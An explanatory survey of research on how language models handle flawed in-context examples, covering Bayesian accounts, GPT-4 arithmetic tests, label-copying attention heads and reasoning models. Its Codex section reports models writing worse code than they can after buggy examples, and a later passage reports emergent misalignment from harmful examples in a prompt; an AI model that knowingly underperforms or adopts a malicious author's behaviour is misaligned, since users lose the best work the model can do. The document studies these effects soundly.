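Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from pretraining. A model predicts the next word of a document better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then an occupation. A model that has learned to do this can also work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. Xie and colleagues call this hidden factor a concept, and write the model's prediction as

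$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model averages the predictions of all the concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the examples and $\theta$ a rival. After $n$ examples, the prompt has multiplied the rival's weight relative to $\theta^*$ by $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-ratio of each example's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under $\theta^*$. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially with $n$.

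This happens if the two concepts differ enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. Prompts are odd because they make jumps that ordinary text doesn't. A list of names and nationalities, for example, jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which no biography does. The inputs also count as evidence, which may help explain why random labels hurt performance so little in the tests by Min and colleagues.

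Xie and colleagues assume that the intended task appeared in pretraining and that it produced the examples. Their account can include flawed demonstrations only if each task has some chance of producing a wrong answer.

### One wrong sum, then two

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt contains sums with the operator hidden, such as "20 ? 30 = 51". The learner considers two rules, "add the numbers" and "add, then add one", and initially assigns the first 99 times the probability of the second. Under either rule, 95 percent of answers follow that rule, 1 percent match the other rule, and 4 percent match neither. Answers that match neither are equally likely under both rules.

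An answer that is one too high is 95 times as likely under the odd rule, and a correct sum is 95 times as likely under the ordinary one. With $c$ correct sums and $w$ answers that are one too high, the odds in favour of ordinary addition are

$$99 \times 95^{\,c-w}$$

| Examples in the prompt | Odds | Probability of the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 1 for addition | 1% |
| One off by one | About even | 49% |
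| Two off by one | 91 to 1 for the odd rule | 99% |
| Three off by one | 8,660 to 1 for the odd rule | 99.99% |
| One off by one, seven correct | 73 trillion to 1 for addition | Practically 0 |
| Three wrong in other ways | 99 to 1 for addition | 1% |

Two examples with the same error are enough to overturn a strong expectation that correct answers are intended, if the prompt contains nothing else. When that error appears once among seven correct sums, it is clearly a slip. Three answers that are wrong in unrelated ways don't change the odds, because neither the correct rule nor the flawed one explains them better.

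The odd rule becomes the more probable one when

$$w - c > \frac{\ln(\text{prior odds})}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

Here the right side is 1.01. Raising the prior odds 10,000-fold adds only about two examples to the number needed. The assumed error rate also matters. If 5 percent of answers matched the other rule by mistake, each example would multiply the odds by 19 instead of 95, and two off-by-one answers would favour the odd rule by only 3.6 to 1.

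The calculation goes wrong when the assumed error rate is far from the truth. With four correct sums and four that are one too high, the formula gives 99 to 1 for addition, the same odds as with no examples. But four such slips in eight answers are very unlikely if they happen 1 percent of the time. The answers are about 480,000 times as probable if the person adds correctly half the time and is one too high the other half. The answers still don't show what the person meant, since someone who was aiming for the odd rule and kept forgetting the extra one would give the same answers.

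*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) includes a controlled test much like this one. Each example had a 95 percent chance of showing the right answer, with the other 5 percent split evenly among 16 wrong answers. The logarithm of the odds grew linearly with the number of examples that identified the task, as the formula predicts, and small transformers trained on such data made fewer errors with more examples. The errors never favoured one rival, so the test doesn't show what happens when they all support the same one.

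### Choosing a known task and learning a new one

The learner in the arithmetic example already knows both rules and only has to choose between them. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse a learner that can also learn a rule it has not seen. In their model, every pretraining task multiplies the input by some slope and adds noise. The tasks form groups, each with its own typical slope and typical inputs.

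They prove that examples change the best possible predictor in two ways. Re-weighting changes the probability of each group, and shifting moves each group's typical slope towards the one that fits the examples. If every input is 1 or −1, the shifted slope after $k$ examples is

$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + k\delta\, w^*}{1 + k\delta}$$

Here $w_m$ is the group's original slope, $w^*$ is the slope in the examples, and $\delta$ is the variance of slopes within a group divided by the variance of the noise.

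Suppose there are two equally likely groups, with slopes of 1 and −1, that $\delta = 1/16$, and that the noise has a variance of 1. The person wants a slope of 1, but every example follows a slope of 1.5. After four examples, the learner has identified the right group, since the group at −1 is about 15,000 times less probable than the group at 1. But the slope of the group at 1 has moved only to 1.1, so the learner would need many more examples to learn the error.

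| Number of wrong examples | Slope the learner uses | Distance from the intended slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

Wrong examples help at first because they still show which known task the person has in mind. With more of them, the learner starts to fit the wrong answers. Lin and Lee call this bounded efficacy, and they prove that over some range of $k$ the expected squared error stays below

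$$\lVert w_\alpha - w^*\rVert^2 (1+d\tau^2)\,\min\{1,\;4k^2\delta^2(1+\tau^2)^2\} \;+\; C_3\,e^{-ck} \;+\; C_4\,e^{-\sqrt{k}/8}$$

where $w_\alpha$ is the intended function, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the inputs, and $c$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ are constants. The two exponential terms come from not yet knowing which task it is, and they shrink with every example. The rest is the damage from fitting wrong answers, which grows until the learner has fully adopted them.

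Adding examples can lower a model's accuracy even when they are all correct. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several. Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent, because the error rises before it falls. They suggest that a few examples can lead the model to perform the wrong task if their inputs look typical of another task it already knows. For instance, they gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the question "What is the color of banana?" The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow, when it should have translated the question.

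They prove that early ascent occurs in their model if the misleading task gives worse predictions than the learner's guess without examples and the tasks within each group are similar enough. Xie and colleagues had attributed the same pattern to the unfamiliar layout of prompts. The LAMBADA scores are consistent with either explanation.

### GPT-4 and the extra one

Lin and Lee tested their prediction on GPT-4 with sums of two-digit numbers. They replaced the plus sign with "(?)" and made every example answer one too high. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave each answer to a new sum.

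| Examples | $a+b$ | $a+b+1$ | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-4 used ordinary addition more often when given one or two wrong examples, but switched to the odd rule with more examples. Without any examples, it often replied that the question was missing information. Even a wrong sum shows that the hidden operation is something like addition, which explains part of the early increase.

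GPT-4 switched rules somewhere between four and eight examples, later than the learner in the arithmetic example. Each new example also seemed to have less effect. Each one multiplied the ratio of $a+b+1$ answers to $a+b$ answers by about 3.5 between two and four examples, but by only about 1.05 between eight and sixteen. These ratios come from many different prompts, so they only roughly show how much one example affects the model on a single prompt.

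If the person did want the extra one, as sixteen such sums would suggest, GPT-4 was right to switch.

Lin and Lee also extended the random-label experiments of Min and colleagues, which had used at most 32 examples, to longer prompts. They tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-4 on five classification datasets. With random labels, the error rate eventually began to rise, after far fewer examples than with correct labels, so prompt length can't fully explain the rise. Random labels may therefore reduce accuracy when there are several hundred examples, even if they do little harm when there are 16.

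The theory applies only to linear tasks with examples that follow one function exactly, so it doesn't cover a prompt in which most answers are right and a few are mistakes.

### Errors that cancel and errors that agree

In the arithmetic example, errors matter only when they support a particular rival rule. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026), by an independent researcher, provides evidence that real systems show a similar pattern. The study covers decision models, which read a text and estimate how likely each answer on a fixed list is to be right. Most of the tests used Jev, a commercial decision model.

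For each text, Bodner put the 20 most similar examples from a labelled pool in the prompt, with at most three per label. Correctly labelled examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points. Bodner then gave some examples in the pool wrong labels, chosen either at random from all the options or from the three options most similar to the right one.

| Share of wrong labels in the pool | Loss with random wrong labels | Loss with plausible wrong labels |
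|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not reported | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 3.9 points | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 10.2 points | 19.3 points |

At each error rate for which Bodner reports both kinds, plausible errors lowered performance nearly twice as much as random ones. The figures for 30 percent errors cover three datasets, and those for other rates cover only two of the three. With 30 percent plausible errors, examples no longer clearly helped Jev compared with a prompt without any. Six other decision models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse than without examples.

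Another test used 1,057 texts whose prompts each contained three examples with the correct label. Bodner deleted some or all of these examples, gave each a different wrong label, or gave them all the same wrong label. Different wrong labels lowered the score by 13.1 points more than deletion did, and using the same wrong label lowered it by a further 13.2 points. The other six models also scored 2.8 to 10.1 points lower when the wrong labels matched than when they differed.

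The arithmetic example would predict this order. Deleting a correct sum divides the odds for addition by 95. Replacing it with an off-by-one answer divides them by 95 twice, once for the lost evidence and once for the new evidence against addition. But in this example, an answer that is wrong in some unrelated way does no more harm than deletion, whereas Jev lost accuracy even when the wrong labels were spread over several options.

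The harm also grew faster than the number of errors. On easy texts, Jev was right about 92 percent of the time with three correct examples. Mislabelling one of them lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, mislabelling two lowered it by 11.4, and mislabelling all three lowered it by 38.2, so keeping one correct example prevented most of the loss.

Checking part of the pool helped only a little. Correcting a random tenth of the labels recovered 0.7 points, and correcting the tenth that appeared most often in prompts recovered 1.0. A random check of a tenth of the labels finds only about a tenth of the errors, so a small gain is to be expected. Bodner recommends dropping an example if a person doubts its label, since a missing example did less harm than a wrong one. Automatically dropping examples whose labels didn't match Jev's own didn't help.

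Random errors do much less damage when there are enough examples for them to cancel out. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, trained a simple classifier on artificial tasks with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. It multiplies each example's input by its label and averages the results:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

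The average points from one class towards the other, and the classifier uses it to label a new input. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected average points the same way but shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so flipping 20 percent leaves 60 percent of its length. In the experiments, with 20 percent of labels flipped and the classes far enough apart, the classifier labelled new inputs almost perfectly while also reproducing the wrong labels of its examples, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

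Chandrupatla and colleagues also report good results with 40 percent of labels flipped, but these are harder to interpret. With 20 examples, at least half the labels would be wrong in about a quarter of prompts, so no learner could label more than about 81 percent of new inputs correctly. These tests also used a simplified linear model, not a full transformer.

*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) does use transformers, again trained on artificial classification tasks. When each label had a 30 percent chance of being replaced by a random wrong one, the transformers classified about as well as standard methods and used essentially the same internal procedure as transformers trained on clean labels. Models like these see noisy labels throughout training, so they could have learned how unreliable labels are. A general-purpose language model has no comparable training on how often a particular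 user makes mistakes.

### Where real models depart from Bayes' rule

In the arithmetic example, the order of the sums makes no difference, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, cite earlier work showing that language models weight examples differently depending on their position. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement. A Bayesian learner gains no information by generating further data from its own predictions, so those predictions should stay the same on average. In some of their tests, the predictions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models, drifted as the models generated more data.

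Real models also get less from each example than Bayes' rule allows. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) multiplies the number of examples by a fitted "efficiency coefficient", $K$, to match the behaviour of real models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* finds that evidence adds up more slowly as the prompt grows, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ for $N$ examples. For $N$ examples that all contain the same error, both changes can be combined in the arithmetic example:

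$$\ln(\text{odds for the odd rule}) = -\ln 99 + K N^{1-\alpha} \ln 95$$

Exact Bayesian inference has $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred examples would count as only ten. The probability of the odd rule would still follow an S-shaped curve, staying low for a while and then rising quickly, and GPT-4 did roughly this with the extra one. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model is doing anything like Bayesian inference.

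A model that simply adds up the evidence for each option can also understate the effect of an error. The one Bodner fitted predicted only half of the extra loss when all the wrong labels agreed. Jev also lost 13.2 points to such errors when the examples were inside the descriptions of the options, and 6.8 points when the same examples were in a separate block. A Bayesian learner would have no obvious reason to treat the two placements differently.

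The expense assistant has to distinguish a slip, a one-off exception and an unstated rule. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets up a small version of this problem. Inputs are numbers from 1 to 16, and normally every number from some threshold upwards has the label 1. Each label has an 8 percent chance of being flipped. In one case, every example fits a threshold of 4 except the number 15, which has the label 0 both times it appears. Both labels could have been flipped by chance, 15 could be an exception, or the real rule could be "4 to 14", in which case 16 should also have the label 0. An exact calculation gives the new rule a probability of 71 percent and the exception 21 percent.

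Small transformers trained on such problems came close to the exact calculation, but fourteen versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. After odd labels at three different numbers, the language models moved their predictions only 9 to 43 percent as far towards the new rule as they should have. A strong initial bias towards thresholds doesn't explain this, because a Bayesian learner that gave the new kind of rule a prior probability of only 1 in 200 would have moved more than 80 percent of the way. The language models also changed their predictions for numbers that the new rule doesn't affect, so they were responding to the odd labels without inferring which rule would explain them.

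Those models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning makes a large difference when a prompt states the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities linking invented proteins to test results. Without reasoning, the models ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the agent.

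*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) found much the same when models had to combine a written description with examples. The models estimated the average behind a list of numbers, and the description stated roughly where that average lay. To a Bayesian learner, the description was worth about 35 extra examples. Without reasoning, no model got even a third of that value from it. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models predicted almost as well as the Bayesian learner. When the prompt added that the description had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, its value to a Bayesian learner fell to five examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this too, by relying less on the description when the examples contradicted it.

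People who put examples in a prompt rarely say how often they make mistakes, so a model usually has to estimate the error rate itself. There is less evidence that reasoning helps with this. In another test by Li and colleagues, models had to decide whether considering the new kind of rule was worth a stated price. When the prompt gave the expected benefit, three models that reasoned before answering weighed the price sensibly. When they had to judge the benefit from the examples alone, only one of them, Qwen 3 8B, finished its reasoning, and it failed to work out the benefit.

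## Does a model that copies a mistake know the right answer?

An assistant that files taxis under meals, as the worker did, may not know that they belong under travel. Or it may be able to file them correctly but copy the worker's mistake anyway. In that case, the problem is how the assistant responds to the examples.

### Codex and the buggy examples

Codex was a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a large collection of public software to write code. A version powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. In an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues asked whether Codex wrote code as well as it could.

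They started from a common definition, on which an AI system is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, they proposed a test based on what a model can do. Suppose a model gives output B when the user would prefer A. It is misaligned if

1. it is capable of giving A instead, and
2. it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

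A model counts as "capable" here if a different prompt, a little extra training or a change to its internals would bring out the ability, or if it can do another task that requires it. An assistant that files taxis under travel after seeing clean examples is therefore capable of doing so. But if it has no way to tell whether the company has a dinner rule, it is not misaligned when it guesses wrong.

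The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that come with tests. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug of a kind that programmers often make. The buggy code usually ran without crashing. One function was meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it returned nothing if the user named the outer planet first. Another split a sentence at underscores instead of spaces. The researchers then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three other problems with either correct or buggy solutions.

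Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

There is good evidence that Codex could write better code, because it did better on the same problems after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell when the user wanted correct code is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code, and they counted this as being able to tell. Their assumption is plausible when the prompt contains such an instruction. Without one, the model would have to infer from the buggy code that the user wanted something better.

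Models often do worse on input unlike their training data, so the buggy code may simply have confused Codex. If so, Codex was not really capable of writing good code after such a prompt. Chen and colleagues think this was unlikely to be a large factor because public code contains plenty of similar bugs, which is a reasonable argument but not a measurement. Qiu and colleagues found that odd input alone can reduce accuracy, but especially in smaller models, whereas the Codex gap grew with model size, so confusion is unlikely to explain all of it.

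### Why larger models had a larger gap

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They explain the Codex result as unwanted imitation. Buggy code in public software is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that has learned this pattern predicts the text better. Larger models learn patterns better, including undesirable ones. But a user wants the best code the model can write, which may not be the most likely continuation.

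McKenzie and colleagues also point out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller ones did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model solves 10 percent of problems after correct examples and 8 percent after buggy ones, and a large model solves 30 and 20 percent. The gap between correct and buggy examples grows from 2 points to 10, but the large model is still the better choice for someone with flawed examples. Some growth in the gap is expected, because the score of a model that solves few problems can't fall by many points.

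The trend may not continue in newer models. McKenzie and colleagues attributed one of the contest's 11 winning tasks to unwanted imitation. It tested a logical argument that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. Small models nearly always accepted this valid argument and larger ones nearly always rejected it, but GPT-4 was almost always right. The correct answer was always "yes", so the small models may have scored well only because they tended to answer "yes".

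Larger models also made the opposite mistake. When the task was to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo, they were more likely than small models to correct the typo. They had evidently learned the usual word but did not use this knowledge as the user wanted.

### Finishing a program that already contains a bug

The flawed examples in the Codex experiment were complete solutions to other problems. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, instead put the bug in the program the model had to finish. Each prompt contained a task description and the first part of a solution. In one dataset, the researchers reversed an operator in a correct solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and kept the change only if it made the program fail its tests. The other dataset used real mistakes from rejected programming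 contest entries that the same people later corrected.

The table shows how often a single attempt by CodeGen, a model with 2 billion parameters, passed all the tests.

| What CodeGen had to work from | Reversed operators | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| First part with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| First part removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| First part with a bug, after another model rewrote the most suspicious line | 24.9% | 7.2% |

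CodeGen did worse with a flawed start than with no start, but this doesn't mean that it copied the bug. It could only add to the code, so the bug stayed, and Dinh and colleagues had chosen bugs that made the normal continuation fail. To succeed, CodeGen had to detect the bug and work around it. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that in 90 percent of cases the model had not adjusted for the bug and had continued the program as if the first part were correct.

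The last row suggests that a model's probabilities can contain a clue to the bug even when the model continues the code as if the bug weren't there. Dinh and colleagues looked for the suspicious line by comparing the probability of each piece of code with that of the most likely alternative. For example, a minus sign may be a mistake if its probability is 5 percent and that of a plus sign is 90 percent. This method helped much less with real mistakes, which are often subtler than a reversed operator. It also reduced success on correct code in the first dataset from 54.9 to 49.6 percent.

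### Bugs that are not in the prompt

Models can also reproduce a programmer's mistake without seeing it in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) found 546 faulty lines in Java software that someone had later fixed. They gave seven models the code before each line and asked them to continue. On average, a model's next line was closer to the fix in 151 cases and closer to the bug in 149. Guo and colleagues report that 44 percent of the models' faulty lines matched the old bug exactly, although their counts for the seven models work out at 40 percent. For GPT-4o, the share was 83 percent.

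GPT-4o also reproduced 151 of the fixes exactly, so it had probably memorised both versions of much of this code. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested the role of memory by searching a large training dataset for 16,899 Java bugs and their fixes, then having small open models complete the code. The models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when the training data contained neither version, or only the fix, and they wrote the bug most often when the data contained only the bug.

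Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the bug and the fix. They scored each line by its least likely token, and the fix scored higher in 68 to 79 percent of pairs. They conclude that a model "knows" the fix should be more probable but can still produce the bug when it generates code.

This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. A model writes code piece by piece, so the probability of a whole line is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose the pieces of a buggy line have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and those of the fixed line are all 0.3. The fixed line scores higher if we compare only the least likely piece of each line, but the model is three times as likely to write the buggy one (0.081 against 0.027). When the training data contained only the bug, a measure based on the product, adjusted for length, scored the buggy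 line higher in 56 percent of pairs for one model, StarCoder2 7B.

Both studies show why a test of copying from examples needs a comparison, although neither runs such a test. A model might write the same bug after correct examples, or with no examples.

### Current coding agents

A coding agent explores an existing codebase, chooses parts of it as a pattern and writes new code over many steps. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests whether security holes in the old code carry over to the new, and concludes that they do. The researchers built two versions of each codebase that differed only in whether the related code was secure, and compared how often agents wrote secure code in each. They also included a baseline, because a difference between the two could mean that insecure code does harm, that secure code helps, or both.

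An agent that copies a security hole may not have noticed it. *PROBE* (2026) tested agents on auditing whole codebases, and they found under 1 percent of the bugs that maintainers fixed. With software designed to guide the audit, the best set-up across ten models found 20.8 percent. At most 8.1 percent of the bugs reported by any set-up were on the maintainers' list, although some of the others were real. But searching a whole codebase is harder than checking one function before imitating it. The agents were especially likely to report local errors such as wrong arithmetic, so they may be better at noticing bugs like those in the Codex experiment than security holes.

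The Codex definition of misalignment doesn't require a model to recognise the mistake it copies. A model that can write secure code, and can tell that the user wants secure code, meets both conditions even if it never notices the security flaw it copied. It is misaligned by this definition, but it would be misleading to say that it knew the code was insecure.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

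A model's final answer can't show whether the model worked out the right answer along the way and then discarded it. Halawi and colleagues looked for signs of this inside 11 language models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 14 classification datasets and up to 40 examples with flipped labels. With 40 flipped examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct.

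A language model processes text in layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers called the hidden state, and after the last layer the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this conversion early:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the rescaled state into word scores. The result shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

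In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and flipped labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. For GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on all but two datasets. From there on, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with flipped ones. When the labels were flipped, on all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. The researchers call this overthinking.

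The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, with and without their later layers.

| Model | Flipped labels, whole model | Flipped labels, later layers removed | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Of these three models, only GPT-J improved a great deal with flipped labels when shortened, and it recovered only about 10 of the 28 points it had lost. With correct labels, the shortened GPT-J scored 64.0 percent, so the remaining layers were enough for the task. The flipped labels must therefore have caused much of the drop in accuracy by layer 16. These results don't show that the model fully works out the right answer before late layers change it.

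GPT-J's early layers were drawing on what "positive" and "negative" normally mean. Halawi and colleagues checked this on a dataset of film reviews by using "A" and "B" as the labels instead. With the real words, stopping early gave better answers than guessing, but with the letters it didn't. If GPT-J had just learned new names for the classes, with "positive" now meaning a bad review, the usual meanings of the words should not have mattered.

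### Parts of the model that copy labels

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. Removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible, which they suspected were a kind of induction head. Ordinary induction heads continue patterns by making B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text.

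The researchers searched for such heads with a toy dataset in which vegetables might have the label "sport". When the model reaches "beet", a false induction head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" more likely. To find such heads, Halawi and colleagues gave each one a score:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

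$\text{Att}(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention to example label $y_i$ when the new input is $x$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels, which is three in the toy dataset. If a head gives 40 percent of its attention to the labels of vegetables and 10 percent to the other labels, it scores $0.4 - 0.1/2 = 0.35$. A head that attends equally to each class scores zero.

Removing the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and flipped labels by an average of 38.9 percent. Removing these heads had little effect when the labels were correct, and removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the same heads seem to copy labels in many tasks.

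Most of the gap remained, though. The researchers may have missed some of the heads involved, or setting the heads' output to zero may have disrupted the model in other ways. When only half the labels were wrong, which is closer to what people put in prompts, removing the five heads closed the gap by only about 15 percent. These heads also copy labels the user intended, so an assistant without them might ignore the company's dinner rule.

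### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads behind these two abilities in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They use "task recognition" narrowly to mean working out which labels are possible, and "task learning" to mean choosing the right label for the input.

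In a language model, each label corresponds to a vector $w$, and a head makes a label more likely when its output $a$ points in that label's direction. The two scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \text{Proj}\,a \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average of } a \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\lVert \text{Proj}\,a \rVert}$$

where $\text{Proj}\,a$ is the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. A head that raises "travel" and "meals" equally can score highly on recognition, but it scores zero on learning because it doesn't favour the right one.

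When Yang and colleagues removed the top 3 percent of recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent, and accuracy fell with it. When they removed the top learning heads instead, the models still mostly chose possible labels, but often the wrong ones, and accuracy fell by about 30 percent.

Altering the examples confirmed the division between learning heads and recognition heads. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left no meaningful link to learn, and removing the learning heads then made almost no difference. When the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, removing the recognition heads did much less harm than before.

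Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. The top 10 percent of induction heads ranked in roughly the top 20 percent for recognition but only in the top half for learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly promote the labels that appear in a prompt instead of picking out the correct one. They suggest this explains why researchers have found that some induction heads help and others mislead.

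This doesn't fully fit the false induction heads in GPT-J, which attended to labels from the same class as the new input and strongly favoured the flipped label over the correct one. That is closer to learning a wrong rule than to listing the possible answers. Repeating the tests of Yang and colleagues with flipped labels would help show which heads pass on a consistent mistake.

### Continuing in character

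Heads that copy labels can't easily explain the Codex result. The three buggy solutions could contain different mistakes, and the new problem needed different code, so there was often no particular bug to copy. The model seems to have copied the general quality of the code instead.

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of person wrote the examples. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models trained on text by many people learn to represent each author's beliefs and goals, because this helps them predict what comes next. After three careless solutions, the most likely fourth solution is one a careless programmer would write.

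Inferring that someone is careless is different from doing what they want. A robot that uses the noisy-rationality model can allow for the person's mistakes when it infers their goal, and then take the best action itself. A model that continues the demonstrations as the person would instead acts with the person's reliability, $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, an assistant could infer exactly what the expense worker wanted and still misfile 27 percent of taxis, because it was predicting the worker's next claim instead of helping with it.

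The same explanation could apply to an author who means harm. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) reports that narrow examples of bad behaviour in a prompt can make a model behave badly in a broad range of situations. A model would do this if it had inferred a malicious author, but not if it had copied only the specific behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this kind of explanation for a related effect. Training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on other topics, which some researchers attribute to an acquired evil persona. Li and colleagues argue that such a persona should affect all topics alike, but they found that harm declined as prompts became less similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

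They did not find the same decline when they put eight examples of harmful answers in a prompt. Across four models, the correlation averaged +0.43, ranging from about zero to +0.77. Their argument against personas therefore applies to training, and a model might still infer a persona from examples in a prompt. The prompting result isn't evidence that models do this, because they seem to have measured distance from the insecure code used in training, which the prompted models had not seen.

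Three explanations of how flawed examples lead to flawed code make different predictions:

| Explanation | After three unrelated bugs | After the same bug three times | After correct code in an unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies particular patterns | Little change | The same bug | Little change |
| The model infers a careless author | More bugs of all kinds | The same bug and perhaps others | Little change |
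| Unfamiliar input confuses the model | Worse code | Worse code with various bugs | Worse code |

More than one of these explanations may be true. GPT-J's response to flipped labels fits copying, while the Codex result fits a careless author or confusion. Other flaws need other explanations. CodeGen often failed to react to a bug at all, and errors in a model's own draft reasoning can also mislead it.

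It is harder to tell whether a model represents an author or has merely learned that bugs tend to occur together, because both would lead to worse code after three unrelated bugs. One test would be to change only a note about who wrote the examples. If the model wrote better code when the note said the author was an expert instead of a beginner, it would be using information about the person as well as the code. Some doubt would remain, because the model could have learned that good code tends to follow code described as an expert's.

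## Do reasoning models still repeat errors in their context, and what reduces it?

The models in the Codex and GPT-J experiments answered straight away. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of thought, in which it can check and revise its steps, so it may catch a mistake in its prompt before repeating it. Researchers have mostly tested this by putting a wrong answer to the question itself in the prompt, rather than wrong answers to other questions.

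### Wrong drafts of the same problem

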